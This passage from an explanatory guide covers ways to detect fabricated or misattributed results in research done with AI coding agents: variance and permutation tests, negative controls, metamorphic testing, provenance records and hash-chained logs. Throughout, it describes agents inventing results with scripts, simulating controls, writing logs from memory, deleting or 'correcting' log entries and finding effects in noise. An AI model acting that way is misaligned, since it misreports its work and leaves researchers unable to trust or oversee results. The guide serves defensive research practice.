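The coin-flipping script from the first section, which marks each episode a success with probability 0.84 or 0.79, passes all of these tests. It produces whole numbers of successes, and its rates and standard deviations vary by the right amount. Its output follows a binomial distribution, as would the results of a real experiment in which every episode has the same chance of success, so no test of the rates alone can distinguish the two. Changing the input might reveal the difference, since real success rates should fall when the task gets harder.

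Invented rates also pass the variance test if their noise is realistic. The table shows the calculated probability that the test would flag invented rates at the 1% level if a script drew them from a bell curve around 85% and claimed 200 episodes per seed.

| Standard deviation of the invented noise | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 point | 24% | 85% | over 99% |
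| 2 points | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 4.5 points | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The variance test is therefore good at finding results that vary far too little, especially with ten or more seeds, but it is unlikely to detect noise of 2 points, even though that is below the floor. Papers with three or five seeds provide very little data to test.

Submission 220 illustrates this well. The results table in *Co-Alignment* doesn't give the number of episodes per run. Rearranging the formula for the floor gives the number that would fit:

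n = p(1 − p)/SD² = 0.855 × 0.145/0.045² ≈ 61

A standard deviation of 4.5 points is thus what about 61 independent episodes would produce by chance alone. The baseline's reported rate of 70.3 ± 5.7% fits about 64 episodes. A reader who knew only these two rows could reasonably conclude that each run had about 60 episodes and see no problem. If the runs had more episodes, the scatter would be above the floor, which would also be acceptable.

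The paper's effect size is consistent too. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations, and the reported rates give

d = (85.5 − 70.3)/√((4.5² + 5.7²)/2) ≈ 2.96

The paper reports 2.97, and rounding can explain the difference. This agreement shows only that the arithmetic is correct. An effect size calculated from invented rates would match too.

The paper's ablation study, in which Li and Song changed parts and settings of the system to see which ones mattered, is more revealing. The best success rate they mention there is 15.6%, far below the 85.5% in the main table. That is 5 out of 32, and the other rates in the ablation figure, such as 12.5% and 9.4%, are also multiples of 1/32 after rounding. These rates look like they came from 32 real episodes, although code that draws from a binomial distribution could also have produced them. If a variant succeeded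 85% of the time, a result of 15.6% in 32 episodes would be 11 standard deviations too low. Much shorter training might explain the gap, but the gap is a better reason to inspect the code than the reported standard deviations are.

Some papers report no scatter to test. In *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026), a researcher at the University of Virginia had Claude Opus 4.6 produce a deliberately absurd paper on protein folding. Its tables had no error bars and no variation between seeds. A fresh session with the same model, acting as reviewer, rejected the paper partly for this reason. It also called the performance losses in the ablation study "suspiciously uniform", though they ranged from 0.026 to 0.083, a threefold difference. The reviewer was right about the paper but did no calculation to support this suspicion.

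### How well the tests work on AI-written papers

None of the benchmark studies described so far reports how often variance or granularity tests catch fabricated numbers in AI-written research, or how often they flag sound ones. The percentages in the table above depend on an assumed kind of fabrication, and nobody seems to have measured how common that kind is.

The closest figure comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues' audit of 144 AI-generated papers. They classified 206 claims as reported results that did not match what the code produced. About six of these (2.9%) involved mathematically impossible values. Most of the others conflicted with the stored logs, a mismatch that tests of the reported numbers alone would not detect.

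Six probably underestimates what a granularity test could find. A language model assigned one main reason to each claim, and the audit placed a claim in this category only if it had found no earlier fault in the data or the experiment. Submission 220's success rate, for instance, counted as a fault in the experiment, so an impossible value there would not have appeared among the six. Even so, the figure doesn't justify relying on these tests as the main defence. They are still useful because they take almost no effort and need no access to the code.

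A group can measure how well the tests work on its own experiments by writing several small scripts that invent results in different ways, mixing their output with results from real runs, and counting how many invented and real results the tests flag. This also shows whether the assumed floor is right, because real runs should rarely fall below it.

### False alarms

Running many tests makes a false alarm likely. If each has a 1% chance of flagging a sound result and 40 of them are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

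1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

A paper that compares ten methods on four tasks has 40 standard deviations to test. One simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result is flagged only if its probability is below 0.025%, instead of 1%. The ten seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points would still be flagged, since their probability is 7 in a million, but a result with a probability of 0.5% would not.

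For the variance test, 33% is the worst case, because it assumes that the rates scatter exactly at the floor. When training adds variation, chance rarely causes a flag. Most false alarms will then come from wrong assumptions about the procedure, such as reading a standard error as a standard deviation or overlooking a fixed list of start conditions. A stricter threshold doesn't prevent these errors, because a wrong assumption can make a sound result look almost arbitrarily unlikely.

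Two flags on the same runs may also be weaker evidence than they seem. A controller's success rate and its average time to reach the target come from the same episodes, so an unusual set of runs can affect both. Simonsohn addressed this problem in a second case, an experiment with general knowledge questions. The means of groups predicted to be similar were too close together, and the scores within each group were too evenly spread. Each pattern occurred in about 21 of every 100,000 simulations. He then checked whether the two tended to occur together by chance and found a correlation of only 0.16, so he could treat them as nearly independent evidence.

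Choosing a test after seeing the numbers is also risky, because any large table contains some odd pattern, and the probability of that exact pattern will always look small. Simonsohn acknowledged that he had tested the standard deviations because they struck him as too similar, so he repeated the test on other papers by the same authors and on comparable studies by other researchers. The anomaly reappeared only in the same authors' papers. A research group can avoid this problem by choosing its tests before the agent runs the experiment, or by repeating a suspicious run with new seeds.

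### What a flag justifies

A flag is a reason to inspect the result, not to accuse anyone. In the two cases Simonsohn investigated, he then obtained the raw data, which ruled out reporting errors and unusual distributions. He recommends contacting the authors privately, giving them ample time to respond, and taking any remaining suspicion only to bodies responsible for investigating it. Committees at two institutions examined the cases, and the researchers in charge of the studies resigned. His 2012 draft uses the phrase "two cases of fraud", but the abstract of the published article, *Just Post It*, uses the more careful "suspected fraud".

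Intent matters less with AI-written code, and inspection is usually easier because the group can read the script, whereas Simonsohn had to ask other researchers for their data. An outside reader often has only the paper, and should first ask what the ± means and how many runs and episodes it was computed from.

Suppose the variance test flags the ten rates because their standard deviation is 0.5 points. The group first checks that this is a standard deviation across seeds and that each seed had 200 episodes. Next, it checks whether the start conditions in the result rows differ between seeds. Finally, it reads the code that wrote those rows. It may find a line that draws numbers from a bell curve, in which case the result is worthless. Or it may find that the code loaded the same trained controller ten times and reset the random-number generator before each test, so that only a little simulated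 sensor noise changed the outcomes of a few episodes. In that case, the 85% is a real measurement of one controller on one set of 200 start conditions, and the group still has to do the other nine training runs.

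## Changing the input to see whether the result responds

A simple experiment can detect the coin-flipping script, although no variance test can. The group replaces the trained controller with one that sends random commands and runs the script again. A real success rate would fall sharply, but the script still reports about 84% because it never runs a controller.

If a number comes from the stated data and procedure, removing or altering either must change the number in a predictable way. A typed-in or simulated number does not change. The group should write down the change it expects before each such test, because almost any outcome can seem reasonable afterwards.

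### Three changes to the controller study

The run with random commands is a negative control, meaning that the effect under study is absent and a sound analysis should find none. Random commands may still succeed when the machine starts close to its target, so suppose the group predicts a success rate of at most 25%. Twenty episodes are enough to test this, because a script that draws each success at random with probability 0.84 has only about an 8 in a billion chance of producing five or fewer.

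The group should make this change itself by saving the random controller under the trained controller's file name. If the group instead asks the agent to add a "random controller" option to a script that simulates results, the agent may simulate the control too, using a probability of 0.05.

Next, the group swaps the start-condition file for one in which every load is too heavy for the motor, so every episode must fail. The hash check should halt this run, and the group then enters the new file's hash so it can continue. If the success rate stays at 84%, the program is getting its start conditions from somewhere else, such as a silent fallback. Swapping in the random controller would not reveal this fault, because the success rate would change even if the start conditions were invented.

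An ablation test disables a component that supposedly matters. Suppose the group credits the new controller's advantage to a part that estimates the load. Without that part, the success rate should fall, mainly for heavy loads. If it doesn't, either the part contributes little, which is a real result, or the code has a bug and the off switch isn't connected to anything. Running both versions with the same seed and comparing them episode by episode usually shows which. If all 200 outcomes are identical, the switch probably isn't connected. If many outcomes differ but the success rate is the same, the switch works and the part makes little difference.

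### The permutation test

Some analyses have no component to remove, only a claimed connection between two columns of data. Suppose the group also has records of 60 trials on the real machine, half of which failed, with 2,000 sensor readings taken before each trial. It asks the agent for a program that predicts failures from the readings. A permutation test breaks the connection by shuffling the outcomes:

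1. Run the whole pipeline on the true data and record its accuracy.
2. Shuffle the outcomes in the raw file, so that each trial keeps its readings but receives another trial's outcome.
3. Run the whole pipeline again, from the first preprocessing step, and record the accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled runs.
5. Count the shuffled runs, b, that did at least as well as the true data, and compute p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

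```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
observed, b = pipeline(raw), 0
for _ in range(B):
    shuffled = raw.copy()
    shuffled["failed"] = rng.permutation(raw["failed"].to_numpy())
    b += pipeline(shuffled) >= observed
p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)
```

If none of 99 shuffled runs reaches the accuracy of the unshuffled run, p is 1/100. If 41 do, p is 42/100, and that accuracy is not unusual for this pipeline.

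The added 1 accounts for the true data. If the readings are unrelated to failure, the true order of outcomes is one of B + 1 equally likely orders, and its chance of ranking among the top b + 1 is (b + 1)/(B + 1). Many programs have divided b by B instead, which can give a p-value of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of 30,000 genes with no real effects and 1,000 shuffles for each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them.

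The average accuracy of the shuffled runs is more useful than p for checking code. Half of the trials failed, so the shuffled runs should average about 50%. If they average 80%, the pipeline is scoring above chance on noise, regardless of the value of p.

### Shuffling too late

Step 3 is to rerun the whole pipeline, because leakage often happens before training. Suppose the agent's program picks the 20 readings that best match the outcomes of all 60 trials, then divides the trials into training and test sets. Some of the 2,000 available readings match by chance, and the ones picked match in the test trials too because the program used those trials to pick them. In a demonstration in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the accuracy of a pipeline with this flaw fell from 93.3% to 51.7% when the selection used only training data.

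If the sensor readings contain no information about failure, a permutation test of the flawed program would give roughly these results:

| Where the shuffle happens | Accuracy with true outcomes | Typical accuracy with shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| After the program has chosen its 20 readings | 93% | 50% |
| In the raw file | 93% | 93% |

The late shuffle makes the result look genuine, with a p-value of 0.01 after 99 shuffles. The program chose the 20 readings to match the true outcomes, so they have no connection to the shuffled ones. If the outcomes are shuffled in the raw file instead, the program chooses 20 new readings that fit the shuffled outcomes just as well, which exposes the leak.

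The same applies to any earlier step that learns from the data, such as filling in missing values or scaling. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) counts every data-driven choice as part of learning, including the choice of algorithm. A fixed conversion from inches to centimetres can safely come before the split because it learns nothing from the data.

The quickest permutation test trains the model once, then shuffles only the outcomes used to score its predictions. Korkmaz (2026) tried this in *bioLeak*, a software package for detecting leakage, on simulated data with no real signal. For three kinds of planted leak, the test gave a significant result in 92% to 100% of cases. Korkmaz counts these as detections of leakage, which makes sense when the data are known to contain no signal. With real data, a researcher would probably read the same result as confirmation of a real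 signal.

Retraining after each shuffle doesn't reveal a leak that is already stored in the data. One of Korkmaz's examples adds a column with each person's average outcome, which raises the model's AUC from 0.54 to 0.92. (The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) If someone shuffles the outcomes but keeps the old column, the AUC drops to about 0.5 and the leak stays hidden. The code has to recompute the column from the shuffled outcomes.

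This kind of control was central to a dispute about cancer research. In 2020, a team that included Gregory Sepich-Poore and Rob Knight reported that microbial DNA in tumour samples could identify the type of cancer, with most models 95% to 100% accurate. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, took 66 kinds of microbe whose raw counts were zero in all 12,803 tumours they used. Because these counts were identical across tumours, they could not distinguish one cancer from another. Gihawi and colleagues then replaced the zeros with the values the original team's normalisation had assigned, and ran that team's classification code. The typical model recognised 94% of the tumours of its cancer type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. The normalisation must have added the information, though Gihawi and colleagues could not determine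 how.

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, replied that the normalisation had no access to the cancer types and that raw counts from single sequencing centres gave similar accuracy. They also scrambled the labels and the counts, and performance fell. That control can rule out a leak in the normalisation only if the normalisation runs again after each scramble. Otherwise, scrambling would break any link between leaked values and cancer types, so performance would fall whether or not the normalisation had leaked. *Nature* retracted the original study in 2024. This analysis predates coding agents, but an agent could easily make the same mistake.

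### Known relations between outputs

Shuffling tests whether a result disappears when it should. Metamorphic testing uses other changes to the input and checks a known relation between the two outputs, even if nobody knows the correct value of either. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the idea with examples such as a program that finds the shortest route through a road network. If every road is two-way, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the program has a fault if it gives two different distances. SilentGuard's count identity is the same kind of relation.

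*Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) writes such a relation as

f(g(X)) = h(f(X))

Here f is the program, X is its input, g is a change to the input and h is the matching change to the output. For an ocean model, g could mirror the coastlines, depths and winds from east to west, and h would mirror the currents. Nobody knows the exact currents, but those from the two runs must be mirror images. Because the planet's rotation deflects moving water to one side, the mirrored run must also reverse the rotation, or a correct program will fail the test.

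*Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) points out that finding valid relations takes time and expertise, and that a failed test doesn't locate the faulty function. Language models can write such tests, but not reliably. In *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025), the best model's tests were correct 85% of the time on one set of programming tasks and 93% on another. When a test written by an agent fails, the test itself may be wrong.

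The relation must also be one that a faulty program would break. A typed-in number passes any test that requires the output to stay the same. For the controller study, a better test is to swap the names "new" and "baseline" in the results file, which must turn a lead of 5 percentage points into a deficit of 5 points. A script that prints typed-in values will still report the lead.

### Agents that find effects in noise

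When an agent chooses the analysis as well as writing the code, the negative control has to test its judgement too. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Adam Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns, without mentioning that he had generated all the values as random noise. He doesn't say which model it used, but the test must date from 2025 or later because Claude Code didn't exist before then.

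Claude reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. When Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, Claude withdrew the finding because it had run about 25 tests, and correcting for them raised the p-value to 0.475. In a new session with the same data, Claude then reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001.

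Correcting for 25 tests would raise that second value only to 0.0025, so the finding would have survived the usual correction. The first session had also called its 0.019 result the strongest in the same file, so at least one of the two analyses was wrong or incomplete. Kucharski could dismiss both findings only because he knew how he had made the data. A group with real data can get a similar advantage by giving the agent a shuffled copy and seeing what it finds.

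*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a formal procedure. The agent analyses a data set to answer a yes-or-no question, giving a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Half of the runs use the real data, and the other half use a copy with every column shuffled independently, which destroys all relationships between columns.

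Both halves also include five changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst: adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic ones, shuffling the names, starting the question with a strong statement that the answer is yes, and starting it with a strong statement that the answer is no. Each change is run 20 times per half, which gives 100 scores for the real data and 100 for the shuffled data.

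The Yes check tests whether the mean score on the real data is above 50 by more than chance would explain. It resamples the 100 scores 10,000 times and counts how often the mean is 50 or lower. The Overlap check compares the distribution of scores on real data with the distribution on shuffled data:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

The overlap is the area that the two curves share. It is 0 if the agent scores real and shuffled data completely differently and 1 if the two score distributions are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues require an overlap below 0.2.

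They first validated the checks on synthetic outcomes whose signal they controlled. For each data set, they fitted a linear model to the real outcome and added noise to its predictions until the signal explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. At 10%, the noise has nine times the variance of the signal. With no signal, every data set failed both checks. As the signal grew, scores generally rose and overlap generally fell. In two cases the scores fell, which was correct because the signal ran opposite to the direction in the question.

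They then tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 real data sets from published research:

| Question about | Mean score, shuffled data | Mean score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' beauty and student ratings | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Tooth loss in humans and other primates | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Footballers' skin tone and red cards | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Nut-cracking by chimpanzees | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
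| Gender and mortgage approval | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Student-teacher ratio and school performance | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Contests between monkey groups | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Hurricane names and precautions | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Page layout and reading speed in dyslexia | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Children and extramarital affairs | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
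| Children's use of social information | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

A yes was therefore not well supported in six of the 11 data sets. This is less serious in five of the six, where the agent's average answer was no, but a single run can still produce a yes, as happened at least once for every data set. Only the school data combined an average above 50 with too much overlap, and they would have passed with a limit of 0.3 instead of 0.2.

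Some answers on shuffled data show how an agent can wrongly answer yes. In one run, the agent compared affairs among people with and without children, got p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, and gave a score of 80 as if these were strong evidence. In another, most of its tests on children's social behaviour found nothing, but it based a score of 70 on a few significant differences between sites. Asking an agent how stable its conclusion was didn't help much, since its estimates on shuffled data had a correlation of only 0.18 with how often other runs gave a higher score.

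Passing both checks doesn't make a conclusion correct. If richer districts have smaller classes and better results, the school data contain a real association between class size and results, which shuffling removes. An agent that wrongly concludes that smaller classes caused the better results would still respond differently to real and shuffled data. The study also used mainly one agent, which may have seen these well-known data sets in training.

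### Using the agent to attack its own result

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want such attempts at refutation to be standard for any claim that an agent helps produce from existing data. They argue that iteration improves software because each version runs against tests that eliminate wrong programs, but data analysis has no comparable way to eliminate wrong conclusions. Each new choice of model or sample adds another plausible story, and an agent can try hundreds before one looks publishable.

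In one demonstration, two agents received the same US health survey and opposite goals. One found that each additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D in the blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point scale (p = 0.0006). The other found no association (p = 0.855).

The agents' estimates conflict less than their conclusions, since the second agent's 95% interval, in the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060 and includes the first agent's estimate. The prompts also told the agents which kinds of analysis to choose, so the example shows how easily an agent can supply a requested conclusion, but not how often agents do this without being asked.

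Fa and Culjak base their proposal on the time that agents save. Researchers have always known that they should try to refute their own claims, but each extra check took time away from the next paper. If an agent can run an analysis in almost no time, it can attempt a refutation just as quickly, so there is less excuse for leaving it out. Fa and Culjak suggest that journals ask for a runnable analysis package, so that reviewers can use their own agents to try to refute the results. They acknowledge that reanalysis can't replace new experiments, since reanalyzing the vitamin D survey can't show what would happen if people took supplements.

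A more basic limit for code is that a wrong program can respond correctly to every change. The version of the controller study that loses 400 difficult start conditions reports a 90% success rate instead of 82%. Its success rate still collapses with random commands, drops to zero with impossible loads, and falls by a few points without the load estimator. It passes all three tests because it does run the controllers, but on the wrong set of starts. A program with a constant factor that makes every result three times too small would also pass. These tests show that the output depends on the input, but only a reference answer can show that its value is right.

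### Cheaper versions

Repeated runs can take a long time. A complete ablation of the load estimator requires training ten more controllers without it, which takes nearly seven hours at 40 minutes each. Switching it off in the trained controllers takes minutes, but may exaggerate its importance because the rest of the controller learned to rely on it. If each run of the failure predictor takes ten minutes, 99 shuffled runs take more than 16 hours. Rewolinski and colleagues' procedure requires 200 agent runs per data set.

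One shuffled run is enough to find a large leak. With 60 trials, chance alone moves the accuracy by about 6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 93% instead of the expected 50% exposes the fault. The group needs the full set of shuffles only if it wants to report a p-value.

For eight of the 11 data sets, Rewolinski and colleagues would have reached the same verdict at least 95% of the time with five to ten runs. The mortgage data needed about 100 runs. Two or three runs are too few for the Yes check, because if all the scores are above 50, every resample will be too, and the p-value will be tiny regardless of the true effect.

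Small data sets work well for finding leaks, since chance matches between readings and outcomes are stronger when there are fewer records. The controller group can keep a version with 50 start conditions and two minutes of training, and rerun the controls on it after every change to the code. This version needs its own expected values, or the tripwires set for 2,000 records and 15 minutes of training will halt it. The small version will also miss faults that appear only at full size, such as a fallback that replaces the simulator when a run takes too long, so the group should repeat the random-command test on the full program before publishing.

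## Recording where every output came from

The controller group now has a full version of its program and a small one for quick controls, and both write a `results.csv` with the same columns. If the small version's file ends up in the main folder, the script that builds the table will read it without raising an error. A few weeks later, nobody may remember which run produced the file behind the published 84%.

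Provenance is the record of which data, code, settings and run produced an artifact or a number. It is the most direct defence against misattributed numbers, which are real measurements and so can pass every plausibility test. It also helps detect selective reporting, since a complete list of runs includes the ones the paper left out.

### What a record contains

A small program, called a wrapper, can start the agent's code and write a record when the code finishes. Here is a complete record for the file with the 4,000 result rows:

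```json
{
  "run": "run-027",
  "parent_runs": ["run-012"],
  "responsible": "coding agent, session 14",
  "command": "python main.py --seeds 0-9 --episodes 200",
  "started": "2026-10-05T17:02:11Z",
  "ended": "2026-10-06T06:51:48Z",
  "exit_code": 0,
  "code": {"commit": "4be19c7", "uncommitted_changes": false},
  "environment": {"container": "sha256:a41e...", "processor": "x86-64"},
  "seeds": [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9],
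  "inputs": {"start_conditions.csv": "sha256:9c1f..."},
  "outputs": {"results.csv": "sha256:e07d...",
              "controllers.zip": "sha256:52b8..."},
  "checks": {"planned": 64, "run": 64, "failed": 0}
}
```

The record identifies files by their hashes because a file's contents can change while its name stays the same. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and its full hashes have 64 characters. The script that builds the table has its own record, which lists `results.csv` as an input. If the hash listed there starts with `e07d`, the table used this run. If it doesn't, the group can look up which run produced the other file, and might find that it was the baseline run that trained for only a few minutes and gave 71%.

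The commit is a saved version of the code in Git, a program that tracks changes to files. If the agent edits the code after saving it, the commit won't match the code that runs, so the wrapper should not start the run when it finds uncommitted changes. The container is a package that holds Python and every library at a fixed version. The times help confirm that the full version ran, because 13 hours and 50 minutes fits 20 training runs of 40 minutes plus the episodes. The small version would have finished in little more than an hour.

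The parent run, run-012, converted the machine's raw recordings into `start_conditions.csv`. If someone later discovers a fault in that conversion, they can find every run that relied on it by searching for run-012.

All of these fields can be correct even when the result is wrong. If no tripwire counted the start conditions, the loader could drop the 400 incomplete ones, and the record would still show the right input file and commit. The record would help only after somebody noticed the fault, by identifying the code responsible and the tables that used its output.

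### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published a general model for such records called PROV. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a data file, a trained controller or a table. An activity, such as a run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that is responsible for an activity.

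In the controller study, the entities and activities form a chain:

```text
raw recordings -> run-012 -> start_conditions.csv -> run-027 -> results.csv -> run-028 -> table
```

A reader can follow the chain backwards from the table to the raw recordings, or forwards from a faulty file to everything that depends on it. The shared vocabulary matters mostly when records leave the group that made them, because groups may use different names for the same relation, such as `parent_runs` and `derived_from`.

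Plans and runs need separate kinds of record, because a line such as "train the baseline with ten seeds" may otherwise look like evidence that the training happened. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a research workbench that records them separately and ties each review to one version of a file. The developers tested it on a session with a wrong first result, a corrected version that had passed review, a later version that nobody had reviewed, and a planned step that never ran. After they exported the session and imported it into another project, the review still applied only to the corrected version.

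An ordinary folder with thorough documentation also contained enough evidence to answer all seven of the developers' inspection questions. For a small project, a careful text file may therefore work as well as special software if someone keeps it up to date.

### Watching the agent instead of asking it

A record is much weaker if the agent writes it from memory. An agent that trained each controller once can still write "ten training runs" because the plan called for ten. K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant that runs on the researcher's own computer, therefore builds its log by observing what the agent does. For each action, it adds one line to a text file, recording the tool, its inputs, the time, the language model, and the files involved with their SHA-256 hashes. It never changes or deletes earlier lines.

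Some actions are easy to observe. When the agent uses a tool to edit a file, the tool's input names that file. But most results come from commands such as `python main.py`, which could do almost anything. K-Dense BYOK handles these by comparing the working folder before and after the command:

| File | Before | After | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `start_conditions.csv` | `9c1f...` | `9c1f...` | Unchanged |
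| `results.csv` | `3d90...` | `e07d...` | Rewritten |
| `controllers.zip` | absent | `52b8...` | New |

If the program printed "results saved" but `results.csv` still had its old hash, the comparison would show that the file came from an earlier run. When two commands finish so close together that either could have made a change, the software labels the link "inferred" instead of "observed". If the only evidence for a link is the model's statement, the software labels it "declared" and never upgrades that label.

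The comparison cannot show whether a program read a file, because reading a file does not change it. If a silent fallback had generated the start conditions from a formula instead of reading them from the file, the table above would be identical. Tools such as ReproZip provide this information by tracing the files that a program opens and the libraries it loads.

K-Dense BYOK also does not yet record library versions or random seeds, so two fields of the controller study's record would be missing or incomplete. It doesn't log steps run on remote computers either, so if the group trained its controllers on a rented server, the log would show only the files that came back.

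The experiment trackers many groups use to save the settings and scores of each training run have the same weakness, because they record only scripts that call them. If the agent tries ten extra seeds in a script without that call, those runs are missing from the tracker and readers can't see that the agent selected among seeds. The wrapper avoids this only if the agent has no other way to start a run, for example because its account cannot use the simulator directly.

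### Making changes to the log visible

An agent that is tidying a folder may delete log entries it considers failed attempts, or "correct" a number so that the log agrees with the paper. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each record gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the new record and h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous one. In Python, the calculation is short:

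```python
def link(previous_hash, record):
    text = previous_hash + json.dumps(record, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

A toy version shows why an edit breaks the chain. Suppose each record is the number of successes in 200 episodes, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new number and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. Someone then changes the second record from 142 to 162.

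| Record | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 158 | 158 | 158 |
| 142, changed to 162 | 248 | 268 |
| 161 | 897 | 037 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at the second record. Replacing the stored 248 with 268 only moves the mismatch to the third record, because 897 depended on 248. It would be easy to find a different record that gives the same hash with the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

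The chain doesn't reveal an edit if the person or program that made it also recalculates all the later hashes. The documentation of waxseal, a Python package for such logs, warns that anyone with write access can do this. The edited chain would be consistent and end in 037, so only someone who had kept the original ending, 897, could tell that it had changed. Deleting the last record would also leave a consistent chain, ending in 248.

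The group should therefore copy the latest hash after every run to a place where the agent cannot write. An automatic email to the supervisor is enough, or a shared folder that the agent's account can only read. Keeping a copy out of the agent's reach also matters in K-Dense BYOK, although its log has no such hash chain. The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but the log is in the project folder and the agent's commands run with the researcher's permissions, so the operating system would not stop a command from overwriting it.

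waxseal offers another protection, which adds a secret key to each entry's seal. After each entry, the software computes the next key by hashing the current one and discards the old key. Since nobody can reverse the hash, a program that gets hold of today's key cannot forge yesterday's entries. The group still has to store the first key somewhere else to check the seals later.

None of this protects a record before it enters the chain. If the agent supplies the wrong seed or input file, the chain preserves the mistake.

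### The PROOF Ladder

A reader can't tell from individual records how much of a project they cover. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026), an astronomer at the University of Washington, proposes a scale for this called the PROOF Ladder (provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability). It is based largely on a checklist that companies use to show that nobody has tampered with their software. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

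| Level | What it adds | In the controller study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Version control, tests that pass, and a researcher's approval of the results | The group approves each step on its own machine |
| 2. Published | Public data and a declaration of how the researchers used AI | The group releases `results.csv` and states which model wrote the code |
| 3. Reproducible | Instructions, file hashes and the authors' statement that they regenerated the results | A run in a clean environment gives the same `results.csv` |
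| 4. Traceable | The raw data, a public history of every file, the prompts, and a log of changes made by hand | A reader can follow every edit from the raw recordings to the table |
| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis, built with a different AI agent, that agrees within published tolerances | A second program gives success rates within, say, 2 points |
| 6. Attested | Public, verifiable statements by independent researchers who also regenerated the results | Other groups confirm the rates using several agents |

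The lower levels show that files are stable and public, not that they are right. The coin-flipping script could reach Level 3, because with a fixed seed it writes the same 4,000 invented rows every time. It could even reach Level 4, although readers would then have everything they need to find the line that invents the rows. Level 5 is the first that requires someone to produce the result in another way, and a new program that ran the simulator would probably give different rates. Barnes says explicitly that the scale does not measure accuracy, and notes that even at Level 6 several agents might introduce the same bug.

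At Level 5, the tolerances have to be in the original publication, so researchers can't choose them after seeing the second result.

### vaibify

Barnes also wrote vaibify, a program that guides a project up the first three levels. It runs the coding agent in a container, so the agent can damage only the files inside. It divides the project into steps with declared inputs, outputs and tests, and a researcher has to approve every step.

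The most useful feature of vaibify is that it detects when a result that was correct when checked has since gone out of date. Suppose a script in step 2 writes a data file that step 8 uses. The researcher approves both steps, and later an agent changes the step 2 script without mentioning it. The result of step 8 is now out of date, even though step 8's own files haven't changed. By default, vaibify checks time stamps every five seconds and uses hashes to see whether file contents still match. If an approved step changes, vaibify marks the steps that depend on it as failed.

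To do this, vaibify has to track which steps depend on each other. It searches code in 11 programming languages for commands that read files. Researchers can add dependencies that the search missed and reject false ones, but any that they overlook too stay untracked. The approvals also have no set standard, so a researcher could approve every step after a glance at the plots.

AI agents wrote all of vaibify's roughly 200,000 lines, and Barnes says he never opened a source file. He relies instead on more than 16,000 unit tests and about 3,000 planted faults that the tests must catch. A group that adopts vaibify should plant a fault of its own, for instance by changing one value in an approved file, and check whether the warning appears. Barnes describes his ideas as "proposals at best or assertions at worst" and has not measured whether vaibify saves time or prevents errors.

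### What researchers release, and what it costs

Few AI research systems come with the material that the higher levels require. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% of systems published code, but only 38% published seeds or execution traces. The 38% includes systems that released only one of the two, so the share with both may be lower. These rates are among the survey's more dependable results, because its coders agreed more often on what a system had released than on judgements such as how autonomous it was. By contrast, the laboratory robot Adam, which made discoveries in yeast genetics in 2009, came from a line of systems that logged hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form.

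Effort alone can't explain the gap for seeds, since the controller study needs only ten small numbers. Traces are a bigger burden because they can be large and may contain private material.

Provenance records take almost no space. The record shown earlier is about a kilobyte, and 4,000 short result rows take perhaps 100 kilobytes. But if the group saved ten values at each of 1,000 time steps in every episode, one run would produce about 320 megabytes, and 50 runs would produce 16 gigabytes. The group can delete these time-step files and keep their hashes, because the same code, seeds and environment should regenerate them. A hash can only confirm that a regenerated file is identical, so the group needs to keep copies of anything it could not regenerate, above all the raw recordings.

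A group that wants identical results years later also needs a copy of the software environment. Barnes notes that the result of a function such as the tangent can differ in the last decimal place between software versions, so vaibify requires an archived copy of the whole container for Level 3. Building a container can take more than an hour.

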